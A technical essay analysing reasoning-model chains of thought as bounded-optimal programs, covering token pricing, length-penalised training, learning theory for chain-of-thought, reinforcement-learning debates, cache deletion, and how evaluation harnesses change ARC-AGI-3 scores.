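The price also affects which weights are best, even when the architecture and the cap stay the same. On the earlier mix of short and long lists, program G scores 0.508 and writes nothing, while S scores 0.950 and writes 52 tokens on average. S is therefore better at prices below about 0.0085, and G is better above that.

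### Half a chain and shorter chains

If S stops after 50 of the 100 elements to halve its token cost, its accuracy is still 1/60, because the product of the remaining elements is equally likely to be any of the 60 possible values. Guessing immediately would give the same accuracy without the cost of 50 tokens.

*Ceiling of a Task* reports that short chains likewise did little for Qwen3 models on the version of this task that uses rotations of an object. The researchers gave the models lists of 4 to 16 rotations, cut the chain off after a set number of tokens, up to 2,048, and forced an answer. The chain helped only from 512 tokens on. The task requires only 4 to 16 running products, so much of the text was probably not strictly necessary.

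A network that multiplies k elements per pass needs only n/k tokens for n elements. With k = 4 and the same final accuracy, S would need 25 tokens and its break-even price would rise to about 0.036. But the small transformers that learned to skip products never did better than chance, so training may not produce a network that saves tokens this way.

### The value of computation

Instead of pricing whole chains, we can ask whether the next step of reasoning is worth taking. Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald proposed a measure for this in 1991, the value of computation. An agent has beliefs b about how good each possible action is, and a computation C would change them to b′. Its value is

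VOC(C, b) = E[ max U(a | b′) ] − max U(a | b) − cost(C)

where U(a | b) is the expected utility of action a under beliefs b, each maximum is over actions, and E averages over the beliefs that the computation might produce. The value is therefore the expected improvement in the decision minus the cost. The agent performs the computation with the highest value and acts when no computation has a positive one.

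For long products in A5, this rule fails if the agent applies it to one token at a time. Every possible answer has probability 1/60 both before and after the first running product, so the improvement is zero, the value is −c, and the agent never starts. *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)* (Oh and Gobet, 2025) describes a model of human planning by Frederick Callaway and colleagues that avoids this by including in the value of each computation the later computations it makes possible. The first token in the list of 100 is then worth 0.888 − 100c, the net gain from the whole chain. After 60 tokens, continuing is worth about 0.888 − 40c, because the agent has already generated the first 60, so an agent that had reason to start the chain also has reason to finish it.

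The formula also doesn't count the computation needed to estimate the value of computation, a weakness Russell and Subramanian found in metalevel rationality. A language model can avoid most of this extra computation if it learns during training when to reason. The decision is then part of the program and takes little extra work while the model runs.

### Training with a price on tokens

De Sabbata, Sumers and colleagues (2024), in *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models*, trained models in this way. Their reward for a chain z on a question x with correct answer y is

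R = log π(y | z, x) − log π(y | x) − γ · l(z)

where π is the model's own probability of producing the answer, l(z) is the number of tokens in the chain, and γ is the price, which they set at 0.1. The first two terms measure how much more probable the chain makes the correct answer.

The researchers started from two small base models, Llama-3.2-3B and Llama-3.1-8B, and questions on science, common sense, arithmetic and logic. For each question the model wrote four chains. They kept the chains with above-average rewards, trained the model on them, and repeated this for five rounds. They compared the result with STaR, an earlier method that trains on chains that led to correct answers, regardless of length. The accuracies in the table are rescaled averages over the four datasets.

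| Model | Method | Accuracy | Tokens written |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | Worked examples in the prompt | 34.8% | 262 |
| | STaR | 47.4% | 223 |
| | Reward with a price | 50.1% | 171 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Worked examples in the prompt | 56.4% | 254 |
| | STaR | 61.9% | 215 |
| | Reward with a price | 63.5% | 146 |

Training with a reward that penalizes reasoning tokens saved 23% and 32% of tokens compared with STaR, and 35% and 42% compared with worked examples. The original workshop abstract of *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models* reported an average saving of 47% over worked examples. The accuracy gains over STaR are within the margins of error, so the safest conclusion is that shorter chains did not reduce accuracy on these datasets. On a separate test of general knowledge, the smaller model scored 2.5 points higher than with STaR and the larger one 3.8 points lower,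 but these differences are also within the margins of error.

A fixed price should shorten chains most where they contribute least. De Sabbata and colleagues tested this, counting a question as easy if the model could answer it without a chain. With the priced reward, the smaller model wrote 72 tokens on easy questions and 145 on hard ones, compared with 128 and 195 under STaR. The larger model's chains were 36% shorter on easy questions than on hard ones under both methods. The price shortened its chains overall but did not make their length depend more on difficulty.

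The reward's logarithmic scale also matters. Raising the probability of a correct answer from 1/60 to 0.905 is a gain of about 4.0, but at γ = 0.1 a chain of 100 tokens incurs a penalty of 10. The reward would therefore reject S's chain on a list of 100 elements, whereas a reward based directly on accuracy would justify a penalty of up to 0.0089 per token. An average chain of 146 tokens would have to make the correct answer over two million times more probable to offset its penalty. If we take the formula literally, the trained models were probably still writing more than their reward justified. Their training compared only four chains per question, which pushes the model towards better chains but doesn't establish that any of them is the best.

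From 2025 on, researchers added similar penalties to the reinforcement learning of reasoning models. Wu and colleagues describe several versions, which set different optimisation problems:

- Arora and Zanette reward answers that are correct and concise, which is close to a fixed price.
- LCPO, by Aggarwal and Welleck, penalises the distance between the chain's length and a target. A model that finishes early may therefore score higher by padding its chain.
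- LASER penalises length more heavily on easy questions. Any fixed price already favours short chains there, so this one moves the optimum further in the same direction.
- IBPO limits the overall budget and lets the model spend more of it on hard questions.
- BRPO samples different budgets during training and rewards the model at each of them, which resembles a stochastic deadline.

Because these methods have different optima, anyone comparing their token savings needs to state what each reward was meant to achieve. A price per token favors shorter chains, while LCPO penalizes a chain that falls short of its target length.

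Penalties also cannot shorten every chain indefinitely. *Ceiling of a Task* proves that if a shallow circuit could write a model's chain on all but a fraction λ of inputs, the model's accuracy is at most the ceiling plus λ. To be right on 90% of long random products in A5, a model must therefore write a chain that needs serial work on at least 88% of them. Training can remove repetition and connecting phrases, but once only the steps that depend on earlier ones remain, further compression lowers accuracy unless each forward pass does more of the computation.

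### How many tokens does a question need?

The optimum at a given price depends on how accuracy changes with the length of the reasoning. Lee, Che and Peng (2025), in *How Well do LLMs Compress Their Own Chain-of-Thought?*, measured this on three sets of mathematics problems with models from 2024, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They used 31 prompts that asked for shorter reasoning, for example by limiting the number of words, banning spaces, or requiring Chinese. Most of the prompts fell on nearly the same curve of accuracy against length, so the length of the reasoning mattered much more than its style.

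Their figures for GPT-4o on the mathematics problems of MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark, show how the best prompt depends on the price of tokens. The last three columns give accuracy minus the price of the tokens used.

| Prompt | Accuracy | Tokens | Price 0.00001 | Price 0.0005 | Price 0.005 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 42% | 10 | 0.420 | 0.415 | 0.370 |
| Do not use proper grammar | 79% | 189 | 0.788 | 0.696 | −0.155 |
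| Think step by step | 81% | 586 | 0.804 | 0.517 | −2.120 |

Full reasoning is best when tokens are almost free, terse reasoning is best at moderate prices, and direct answers are best when tokens are expensive. Terse reasoning becomes better than full reasoning at a price of about 0.00005 per token, because the extra 397 tokens in full reasoning raise accuracy by only two points. Direct answers become better than terse reasoning at about 0.002 per token.

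Lee and colleagues also found that, on a given question, a model usually succeeded when its chain of thought was above some length and failed when it was below. They call this threshold the question's token complexity. On one problem from MATH-500, the threshold for Claude 3.5 Sonnet was about 53 tokens, and all but two of the 31 prompts gave results consistent with it. If questions do have such thresholds, the best policy at a price c is to write exactly as many tokens as the question requires when their total price is less than the accuracy gained, and otherwise to answer immediately.

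By this standard the prompts were wasteful. On MATH-500, GPT-4o wrote an average of 635 tokens when asked to think step by step and 505 when asked to be concise. Lee and colleagues estimate that 172 would have been enough if each response had been the right length for its question. But the threshold isn't available to a model until it has solved the problem, so the estimate is a lower bound that perhaps no model can reach.

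Across models and datasets, a threshold on length correctly classified about 90% to 97% of successes and failures. Lee and colleagues chose each question's threshold to fit the same 31 results they tested it on, so this accuracy is less impressive than it sounds. If a model gets a question right with 30 of the 31 prompts, a threshold below every observed length classifies 97% of the results correctly. The threshold is also specific to one model, unlike the proven lower bounds on chain length, which hold for every program on a given machine. A model with better weights might solve the same question in fewer tokens.

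### Chains that are too long

Even when tokens are free, a program can lose accuracy by writing too long a chain. Suppose S finishes its 100 multiplications but keeps copying the result, with the same 0.001 risk of a mistake per token. After 500 unnecessary copies, its accuracy has fallen from 0.905 to about 0.549. S could have stopped earlier on the same machine, so the loss comes from the program.

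*How does Chain of Thought decompose complex tasks?* (Nadgir, Balasubramanian and Chaudhari, 2026) derives a best chain length from a theory of learning. It treats each step as a choice among m plausible options, and argues that the probability of a wrong choice grows in proportion to m^(2/d), where d is the number of dimensions along which the inputs vary. A chain of n steps can pick out one of N = m^n answers. The chain's error is at most the sum of its steps' errors, so the bound on it is proportional to n · m^(2/d), while the bound for a direct answer is proportional to N^(2/d). With 4,096 possible answers and d = 3, the bounds compare as follows.

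| Steps | Options per step | Relative error bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,096 | 256 |
| 2 | 64 | 32 |
| 4 | 8 | 16 |
| 6 | 4 | 15.1 |
| 12 | 2 | 19.0 |

Splitting one large choice into a few smaller ones helps a lot at first, but after six steps the choices are already easy, and further steps mainly add opportunities for error. In general, the best number of options per step is e^(d/2), about 4.5 here. For tasks with few possible answers, a chain may do worse than a direct answer.

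This theory does not explain why a chain is necessary for A5. There are only 60 possible answers, and each of the 100 steps is again a choice among 60, so the formula gives the chain a bound 100 times as high as a direct answer. Yet the chain can be perfect, while one pass can do little better than guess on long enough lists. The theory assumes that inputs with the same answer lie close together, but in A5 replacing a single element changes the product. This assumption also mattered in Nadgir and colleagues' experiment with images. Errors increased with the number of groups, as predicted, when they grouped the images by meaning, but the pattern disappeared when the groups were random. The theory is therefore a better guide to questions that a network can nearly answer from similar examples than to serial tasks.

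Chains can also be too long because they started badly. Oh and Gobet cite a 2025 study by Luo and colleagues in which models that began with a poor approach lost almost 20% in accuracy and seldom recovered. The value of another token then depends on whether the chain so far is worth continuing, which a uniform price cannot reflect.

### Changing strategy without a price

Hu, Roshan and Varma (2026) ask in *Are More Tokens Rational?* whether models limit their computation even when nothing penalises them for using more. They gave models a table of trials, each listing the values of several yes-or-no variables and an outcome. Two of the variables determined the outcome through a logical function such as AND, and the model had to find which two. In one strategy, called permutation, the model checks each pair against all the trials. In the other, called elimination, it goes through the trials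 one at a time and crosses out every pair that doesn't fit.

The 3,000 problems had 3 to 16 variables, and so 3 to 120 possible pairs. DeepSeek-R1 and the reasoning version of Qwen3-Next mostly checked pairs in turn when there were very few variables, but increasingly used elimination as the number of variables grew. So did the corresponding models without a separate reasoning phase. The shift was weaker for XOR, where the outcome is yes if exactly one of the two variables is yes, and for its opposite, XNOR. On these functions the Qwen models almost always kept checking pairs. The reasoning models' accuracy stayed nearly perfect throughout.

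Hu and colleagues say that the training had no explicit reward for saving computation, and they conclude that "resource rationality is an emergent property of inference-time scaling itself." For that to be true, the strategy the models chose must have the highest accuracy minus a penalty for computation, or at least a higher value than the alternative. A change of strategy alone doesn't show this. Hu and colleagues did not calculate the optimum. They measured response length, but not how long each strategy would have taken on the same problems, and by their own analysis both strategies have the same worst-case running time.

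An XOR trial can rule out more pairs on average than an AND trial, which counts against their explanation that elimination isn't worthwhile for XOR because each trial rules out few pairs. Suppose that in a trial with 16 variables, eight are yes and eight are no. If the function is AND, a positive outcome leaves 28 of the 120 pairs and a negative one leaves 92, for an average of about 77. With XOR the numbers are 64 and 56, for an average of about 60. Elimination may still be harder with XOR, because a positive AND trial lets the model cross out whole variables, while an XOR trial leaves a long list of pairs to track. Whether elimination then uses more tokens than checking every pair is unknown, because nobody has compared token counts for the two strategies.

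The classification of strategies is uncertain too. Another language model, Kimi-K2, labelled the strategy in each response and agreed with human labels on 86 of 100 test cases. That is adequate for detecting a large shift, but the errors could distort the trend if they are more common on longer responses. The best statistical model, based on the number of pairs and trials, had a pseudo-R² of 0.160, so it leaves most of the variation in strategy unexplained.

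The study is good evidence that models change their method with the size of the problem even when the reward puts no price on tokens. Other explanations also fit this result. Models may have learned from human text that people check short lists one by one and narrow down long ones, or a cap on output length during training may have acted as a fixed deadline. Hu and colleagues suggest that longer reasoning may reflect difficulty in keeping track of intermediate results through attention, rather than a deliberate allocation of effort. A direct test would make the same model solve the same problems with each strategy, record accuracy and tokens, and check whether the strategy it chooses when left free is the better one at some plausible price.

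## Does training find the best program for the larger machine?

A bounded-optimal program for M_T always exists, but training has to find it among all possible settings of the weights. Training may fail because its signal has a different optimum from the utility function, or because the search stops before reaching the optimum even with the right signal. When utility depends only on the answer, the signal that best matches it also gives the search the least guidance.

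### What each training signal grades

Let x be a question, y its correct answer, and π_θ the probability that a model with weights θ gives to a piece of text. For next-token prediction, someone supplies a chain c* of T tokens, and training maximises

J_text(θ) = E[ log π_θ(c*_1 | x) + log π_θ(c*_2 | x, c*_1) + … + log π_θ(y | x, c*) ]

With an outcome reward, the model writes its own chain c and answer a, and training maximises

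J_outcome(θ) = E[ 1 if a = y, otherwise 0 ]

Step-by-step grading adds a grade g for each step of the model's own chain, with a weight λ that sets how much the steps count:

J_step(θ) = E[ (1 if a = y, otherwise 0) + λ · (g(c_1) + g(c_2) + …) ]

Suppose the question is 17 × 24 and the model is trained to predict the text in the first row of the table, token by token. The third column counts how many of the ten numbers in the chain and answer match that text, as a rough substitute for the sum of log probabilities.

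| Chain | Answer | Matches with the supplied text | Outcome reward | Correct steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 × 20 = 340, 17 × 4 = 68, 340 + 68 = 408 | 408 | 10 of 10 | 1 | 3 of 3 |
| 24 × 10 = 240, 24 × 7 = 168, 240 + 168 = 408 | 408 | 2 of 10 | 1 | 3 of 3 |
| 17 × 20 = 350, 17 × 4 = 58, 350 + 58 = 408 | 408 | 6 of 10 | 1 | 1 of 3 |
| 17 × 20 = 340, 17 × 4 = 68, 340 + 68 = 418 | 418 | 8 of 10 | 0 | 2 of 3 |

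Next-token prediction favours the near-copy that ends in 418 over the valid calculation that starts from 24 × 10. An outcome reward gives the same score to all three chains that end in 408, including the one whose two mistakes cancel out. Step-by-step grading accepts either valid method and penalises the cancelling mistakes.

Next-token prediction treats the chain as output because it scores the chain's wording. An outcome reward scores only the result, so the chain is treated as internal state. Step-by-step grading is between the two, since it restricts the chain without prescribing one text.

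If a correct answer is worth 1 and nothing else matters, J_outcome is the same quantity as V(l, M_T, E), so the program that maximizes it is bounded-optimal by definition. The program that maximizes J_text imitates whoever wrote the text, who may have had a different machine. A person who writes "17 × 24 = 408" without showing the working has done the steps in their head, but a model that learns from this text has to do them in one pass.

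Malach (2023) points out another mismatch in *Auto-Regressive Next-Token Predictors are Universal Learners*. During next-token training, the model always reads the correct earlier tokens (teacher forcing), but in use it reads its own tokens, including any mistakes. Training with an outcome reward avoids this mismatch because the model practises on chains it has written itself.

In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), OpenAI states that its automated graders do not receive the chain during reinforcement learning. This keeps the chain's wording out of the reward, so the chain remains internal state for the purposes of that grading. Training can still change the wording, because the same weights produce the chain and the answer.

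### Learning from visible chains

Malach's main result is that even very simple predictors can learn complicated computations if the training data show the intermediate steps. A linear predictor computes a weighted sum of its inputs and outputs 1 if the sum reaches a threshold. No linear predictor can compute the exclusive or of two bits, which is 1 when exactly one of them is 1. With one intermediate token it becomes possible:

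- c = 1 if x_1 + x_2 ≥ 2
- answer = 1 if x_1 + x_2 − 2c ≥ 1

If both bits are 1, then c = 1 and the second sum is 0, so the answer is 0. A learner that sees only x_1, x_2 and the answer has to discover c. If the learner also sees the chain, c is a label for the first predictor and an input to the second, which splits one hard problem into two easy ones.

The same method works for any circuit of threshold gates, with one token per gate. Malach concludes that a linear predictor can learn any function a Turing machine computes efficiently, if it is trained on a suitable set of chains. Those chains are hard to obtain, because someone or something must already be able to carry out the computation and write down its steps.

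Malach calls the number of intermediate tokens needed the length complexity, and shows that a shorter chain can make learning harder. For example, suppose the task is to compute the parity of an unknown subset of n bits. If each token can be the parity of up to k earlier bits, the chain needs about n/k tokens, but gradient-based methods may need on the order of (n/k)^k steps to learn to compute one of those tokens. For 64 bits, going from k = 2 to k = 8 shortens the chain from about 32 tokens to 8 and raises the estimated number of steps from about 1,000 to 17 million. A program with fewer tokens may therefore be better when tokens are penalized, but much harder to find.

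Malach also trained a network with 775 million parameters and no attention to multiply four-digit numbers by writing out every step of the usual method. It got 96.9% of products exactly right, the same as a specialised transformer with 7 billion parameters. GPT-4 at the time got 5.3%. The network had the advantage of special tokens for pairs of digits, which made the single-digit products easy to look up.

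In Malach's theory, each position in the chain has its own predictor, so the number of training examples grows with the length of the chain. A language model instead uses the same weights at every position. Joshi, Vardi and colleagues (2025) model this in *A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought*, where the same unknown program f, from a class F, writes each of T tokens, and the last token is the answer. The learner sees either whole chains or only the answers, and has to predict the answers to new questions.

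If F is finite, the number of examples needed is at most

(2/ε) · (log |F| + log(1/δ))

where ε is the error rate the learner may have and δ is the probability that it does worse. The bound doesn't contain T, and it holds with or without visible chains, because |F| programs can produce at most |F| different ways of answering. For a network with a billion 16-bit weights and an error rate of 10%, it comes to about 2 × 10^11 examples. That figure is too large to be of practical use, but it is the same for chains of ten tokens and of ten million.

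The VC dimension d is a finer measure than |F|. It is the largest number of inputs on which F can produce every possible pattern of yes-or-no outputs. On N inputs, such a class can produce at most about (eN/d)^d patterns. If the learner is given m whole chains, only f's outputs on the mT prefixes in those chains matter. If it is given only the answers, each chain could be any of about 2^T sequences, so the number of relevant prefixes rises to about m · 2^T. Taking the logarithm of the number of patterns gives a number of examples proportional to d · log T with visible chains and d · T without.

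*Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning* (Hanneke, Mehalel and Moran, 2026) removes the factor log T, so the number of examples needed does not depend on the chain's length when the chains are visible. When only the answers are visible, essentially every natural growth rate between constant and linear in the chain's length occurs for some class of programs.

Altabaa, Lafferty and Montasser (2026), in *Optimal Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Learning via Bagging*, then gave a simple algorithm that needs the fewest possible examples, up to a constant factor, when there are two kinds of token. It trains several programs on random resamples of the data and takes a majority vote on each token. A single program that fits all the training chains can need more examples as T grows, because it has to be right at every step. The vote is right if most of the programs are right at each step, even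 if different programs fail at different steps. Altabaa and colleagues count a chain as wrong if any token differs from the original, which is stricter than a utility that depends only on the answer.

All these results assume that some program in F wrote every training chain without error. In bounded-optimality terms, the demonstrator's behaviour must already be in the feasible set of the learner's machine. Chains from another copy of the same architecture can meet this condition, but human text generally doesn't.

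### Why answers alone can be too little

A small number of examples is enough only if the learner can find a program that fits them, and visible chains help most with this search. Joshi and colleagues study programs that are linear predictors reading the last d bits of the text. A learner that sees whole chains can find suitable weights by linear programming, which takes polynomial time. Under a standard cryptographic assumption, no algorithm can learn every program in the class in polynomial time from the answers alone.

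The proof shows that these predictors, run for enough steps, can simulate any threshold circuit of constant depth and polynomial size. A method for learning the predictors from answers would therefore also learn everything in TC⁰, the class of problems such circuits can solve, and would break encryption schemes like RSA.

| | Answers only | Whole chains |
|---|---|---|
| Examples, for a class with VC dimension d | From constant to d · T, depending on the class | No growth with T |
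| Computation, if single steps are easy to learn | Can be intractable | Polynomial |

This result also applies to reinforcement learning that starts from random weights. An outcome grader only compares the model's answer with the correct one, so anyone who has the questions and answers can run the whole training procedure, including the sampling of chains. That makes the procedure one of the algorithms the theorem covers. This argument doesn't extend to pretrained weights, because they contain information from texts in which people showed their working.

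Joshi and colleagues also describe a class of programs that is both universal and easy to learn from visible chains. Each program imitates a Turing machine with one token per step, as Merrill and Sabharwal's transformer does. The method for recovering the tape from these tokens is the same for every machine, so the learner only has to read the machine's table of rules off the examples. For a machine with ten states, the formula gives about 5,000 chains for 95% accuracy with 95% confidence, whether the machine runs for a thousand steps or a million.

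Kim and Suzuki (2024), in *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought*, show the same contrast for gradient descent on a one-layer transformer, again with the task of computing parity over an unknown subset of bits. The parities of any two different subsets are uncorrelated on random inputs, so the average gradient is almost the same whichever subset is correct, and small errors in the gradient are enough to hide the difference. They prove that without grades for intermediate steps, training on an exponentially large sample needs a number of updates that is exponential in the number of bits. Their bound for smaller samples is weaker. The limit is specific to gradient methods, since Gaussian elimination solves the problem quickly from the same examples.

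To provide intermediate steps, they split the parity of k bits into a tree of parities of two. For eight bits, the chain contains four parities of pairs, then two parities of those, then the answer. The loss adds up the errors at all of these steps:

L = (1/2n) · Σ_m ‖x̂_m − x_m‖²

where n is the number of examples, x_m the correct values at step m, and x̂_m the model's values. Each step now depends on only two earlier values. The correct pair predicts x_m perfectly and every other pair is uninformative, so the right weights stand out in the gradient. With teacher forcing, a single update is enough.

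They also prove that the model learns in log₂ k updates without teacher forcing, when it reads its own intermediate values. This requires a filter that blocks later steps until the earlier ones carry information. The loss still compares every step with its correct value, so the result applies to step-by-step grading, not to an outcome reward.

Kim and Suzuki's experiments used 64-bit inputs with k up to 32. One model wrote out all the intermediate values, but its loss depended only on the final answer, and it did no better than guessing. With the same kind of layer and a loss that included the intermediate values, training succeeded when it used either teacher forcing or the filter. Without either, the intermediate values improved but the final answer did not. A suitable program therefore existed on the machine in every case, and whether gradient descent found it depended on the training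 signal. Kim and Suzuki tailored the network to the task, with a fixed feed-forward function that turns sums into parities, so the speed of learning doesn't carry over to ordinary transformers.

### Chains longer than those in training

A model that has learned from chains of 1,000 tokens may fail at 2,000. Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues (2026), in *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)*, ask which tasks a transformer can learn in a way that carries over to greater lengths. They use C-RASP, a small programming language based on counting that predicted such success well in earlier experiments. They prove that if a C-RASP program can write the chain for a yes-or-no task, the task is in TC⁰.

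Kraus and colleagues assume an idealised learner that sees ever longer examples and prefers simple solutions. In these solutions, the interaction between two positions depends only on the distance between them, or vanishes when they are far apart. With a fixed vocabulary and standard positional encodings, such a learner will fail on any task outside TC⁰ at some length greater than it has seen, however long its examples get. This is consistent with the theorems that reasoning tokens take transformers beyond TC⁰, because those theorems show only that suitable weights exist.

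The difficulty is that a Turing machine has to return to an arbitrary cell of its tape and find the latest of several symbols written there. Merrill and Sabharwal's construction does this with the layer-norm hash and a tiny penalty on early writes, but both techniques depend on exact positions in the text.

Kraus and colleagues solve the addressing problem with signpost tokens. Each cell has its own token as a name, which the chain repeats whenever the machine visits the cell. So that the model doesn't have to search for the latest symbol, the chain records only changes, each with the old and the new value. Suppose a cell starts at 0 and the chain later contains the changes 0→1, 1→0 and 0→1. There are two changes to 1 and one to 0, so the cell now holds 1. The model can work this out from the counts without knowing which change came last.

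With this notation, they prove that the idealised learner can learn to imitate any Turing machine at every length, using a chain whose length is proportional to the machine's running time. The number of signposts has to grow with the size of the problem, but a real model has a fixed context window, so a large but finite number is enough.

The experiments used transformers with 25 million parameters, trained on lengths up to 30 or 50 and tested at up to twice that. On parity, recording changes let the models generalise to double the training length, while an ordinary chain failed. On rearrangements of five objects, signposts worked up to about 1.7 times the training length, and adding the record of changes improved the results further. The models learned the notation from prepared chains by ordinary gradient descent, which the theorem does not cover. A model trained with an outcome reward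 would be free to invent such a notation, but the experiments don't test whether it would.

### Does reinforcement learning create new abilities?

Reasoning models start from pretrained weights, and in the thought MDP, thinking emerges only if the initial policy already does better after thinking. Researchers disagree about how far reinforcement learning can go beyond what the pretrained model could already do.

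The usual algorithms can learn only from answers the model happens to produce. In a common method, the model writes G answers to the same question, and training adjusts the probability of answer i in proportion to

A_i = r_i − (r_1 + … + r_G)/G

where r_i is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. If all the answers are wrong, every A_i is zero and the question teaches the model nothing. With 16 attempts and a 1% chance of success on each, about 15% of such questions produce at least one correct answer. At a chance of one in 10,000, only about 0.16% do.

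Researchers measure what a model can already do with pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts is correct. For a question that the model solves with probability p,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

and the score on a benchmark is the average over its questions. Suppose a base model solves each of two questions 10% of the time, and after training it always solves one and never the other. Its pass@1 has risen from 0.10 to 0.50, but its pass@64 has fallen from 0.999 to 0.50.

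Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, found this pattern in real models. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts, k, grew. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model led by about nine percentage points at k = 128. Yue and colleagues concluded that training mainly makes the model more likely to choose reasoning paths it could already produce.

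One reply is that pass@k counts lucky guesses as successes. Answers to AIME problems are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one about 64% of the time. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) counted an attempt as successful only if both its chain and its answer were correct. By this measure, the trained model did better than its base model on AIME problems at every k up to 1,024. Another language model judged the chains, so the result depends on how well that judge recognises faulty reasoning.

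Another reply is that earlier training runs were too short and too narrow. In *ProRL* (2025), Liu, Diao and colleagues trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters for more than 2,000 steps on mathematics, code, science, logic puzzles and instructions. Its pass@1 rose by 14.7 percentage points on mathematics and 54.8 on logic puzzles. The trained model also succeeded on some tasks where the base model failed on every attempt. This is better evidence for new abilities than a rise in pass@1, though the base model's success rate on those tasks may have been too low for the test to detect.

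Part of the disagreement is about what counts as new. A model that samples from its probabilities gives almost every chain some chance, however small, so its pass@k approaches 1 as k grows. By that measure, raising a success rate from one in a billion to 90% would count only as selection, although nobody could have used the original ability.

Bounded optimality gives a clearer standard. If the machine allows one attempt of T tokens, only pass@1 affects the utility, and any increase in it counts in full, whatever the cause. A machine that allows k attempts and has a checker to pick out a correct one is a different machine with k times the token budget, and its best program may spread its attempts over more methods. The fall in pass@k that Yue and colleagues observed is therefore not a failure to optimise for a single attempt. The fall does matter for training's search for better programs,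 because a model that has stopped trying a method can no longer learn from the cases when that method works.

Neither side's evidence shows that training finds the best program. The small transformers on A5 were given worked examples before they were trained on an outcome reward, and the hardness results suggest why this may matter. On a serial task, most early attempts that reach the right answer do so by luck, and rewarding them does not identify which intermediate steps were useful.

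### Learning what to keep in memory

Reinforcement learning can also train decisions that don't appear in the text. In *Neural Garbage Collection*, Li, Hamid and colleagues (2026) trained a model to reason while deleting parts of its cache, the stored vectors from earlier positions. At regular intervals, the model scores blocks of 32 cache entries by how much its most recent tokens attend to them, randomly selects blocks to keep, favouring those with high scores, and permanently deletes the rest.

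Each selection is an action with a known probability, so the same reward can train it. Leaving out the averaging, the objective for attempt i is

A_i · [ sum of log π_θ(token) + sum of log π_θ(blocks kept) ]

where both sums run over everything the model did in that attempt. If the answer is better than the group's average, training makes both the tokens and the deletions more probable. There is no separate target for good memory use and no separate network for it, since the scores come from the model's own attention.

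The designer still decides how much to delete. In the main experiment, the model deleted half of its cache after every 256 new tokens. If the cache holds C entries just before one deletion, it holds C/2 + 256 just before the next, so this peak size settles at 512 however long the chain is.

Li and colleagues tested this on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Their 1.5-billion-parameter model got almost no answers right before training. After training, it solved 49.6% of new puzzles with a peak cache 2.4 times smaller than normal. The best of four fixed rules for deleting cache entries reached 21.2%, but Li and colleagues applied those rules to a model that had trained with a full cache, without any deletions.

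A fairer comparison is a version that trained with deletions but received no reward signal for choosing them. It reached 35.7%, so learning what to delete added about 14 points. Training also has to account for which entries were still present when the model wrote each token. Accuracy fell to 2.5% in a version that ignored this.

The model's accuracy on AMC and AIME competition problems stayed fairly close to that of a model with a full cache when its peak cache was two to three times smaller, but fell with heavier deletion. Stating the deletion rate in the prompt during training and testing raised accuracy on Countdown by 8 to 13 points at the tightest limits.

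When cache entries are permanently deleted, the token string is no longer the machine's whole internal state. Two runs can contain the same text but different cache entries, and so continue differently. The weights determine both what the model writes and which parts of its earlier work it can still use. An outcome reward doesn't prescribe either, so training can fit the chain to the available memory, for example by teaching the model to restate a result before the block containing it is deleted. Li and colleagues did not establish whether their model does this.

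## What does this change in how reasoning models are judged and interpreted?

A test score estimates V(l, M, E), the value that program l achieves when machine M runs it on tasks E. People usually attribute the score to the model, and so to l alone. This does little harm for a model that answers in one pass, because M hardly varies. For a reasoning model, M includes the token budget and the software that determines what each pass can read, and changing these can affect the score as much as switching to a new model does.

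### One model, two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of turn-based puzzle games that come without instructions. The player must find out by experiment what the controls do and what counts as winning, and the score compares the number of actions taken with the number people needed. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results from September 2026 for OpenAI's flagship model on two harnesses, the programs that show the model the state of the game and pass its moves back. The Standard harness carries forward only the notes that the model saves. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations (OpenAI calls this compaction).

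| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Total cost | Provider Adapter | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | $49,791 | 96.7% | $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5% | $38,166 | 98.0% | $21,298 |
| Medium | 38.6% | $48,090 | 98.4% | $19,285 |
| High | 54.8% | $40,705 | 99.9% | $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | $37,317 | 98.4% | $18,147 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | $26,098 | 98.6% | $17,332 |

Astra's best scores, 62.7% on the Standard harness and 99.9% on the Provider Adapter, come from different effort settings. When the settings match, the gap is 36 points at maximum effort and 45 at high. The harness affects the score more than the effort setting does. With reasoning set to "none", Astra scored far higher on the Provider Adapter than on the Standard harness at maximum effort.

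Astra at the setting "none" is still not the one-pass machine M_0, because over a whole game it writes moves and notes and reads some of them back, so results can pass from one turn to the next. This setting should leave little separate reasoning to preserve, so most of the adapter's 61.5-point lead there probably comes from how the adapter handles the rest of the history.

OpenAI had already run a similar comparison on Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. Sol scored 13.3% on the public games with this harness. When OpenAI retained the reasoning and used compaction instead of dropping the oldest messages, the score rose to 38.3% and Sol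 used about a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI was testing its own model, and it changed both settings together, so we can't tell how much each contributed.

OpenAI also says that it trains its models with their reasoning retained. The official harness therefore ran Sol's weights on a different machine from the one they were trained for. The invented programs G and S had the same problem when run on each other's machines. The Standard harness score is the relevant one for anyone whose own software discards reasoning in the same way, but a low score there doesn't show that the weights are bad.

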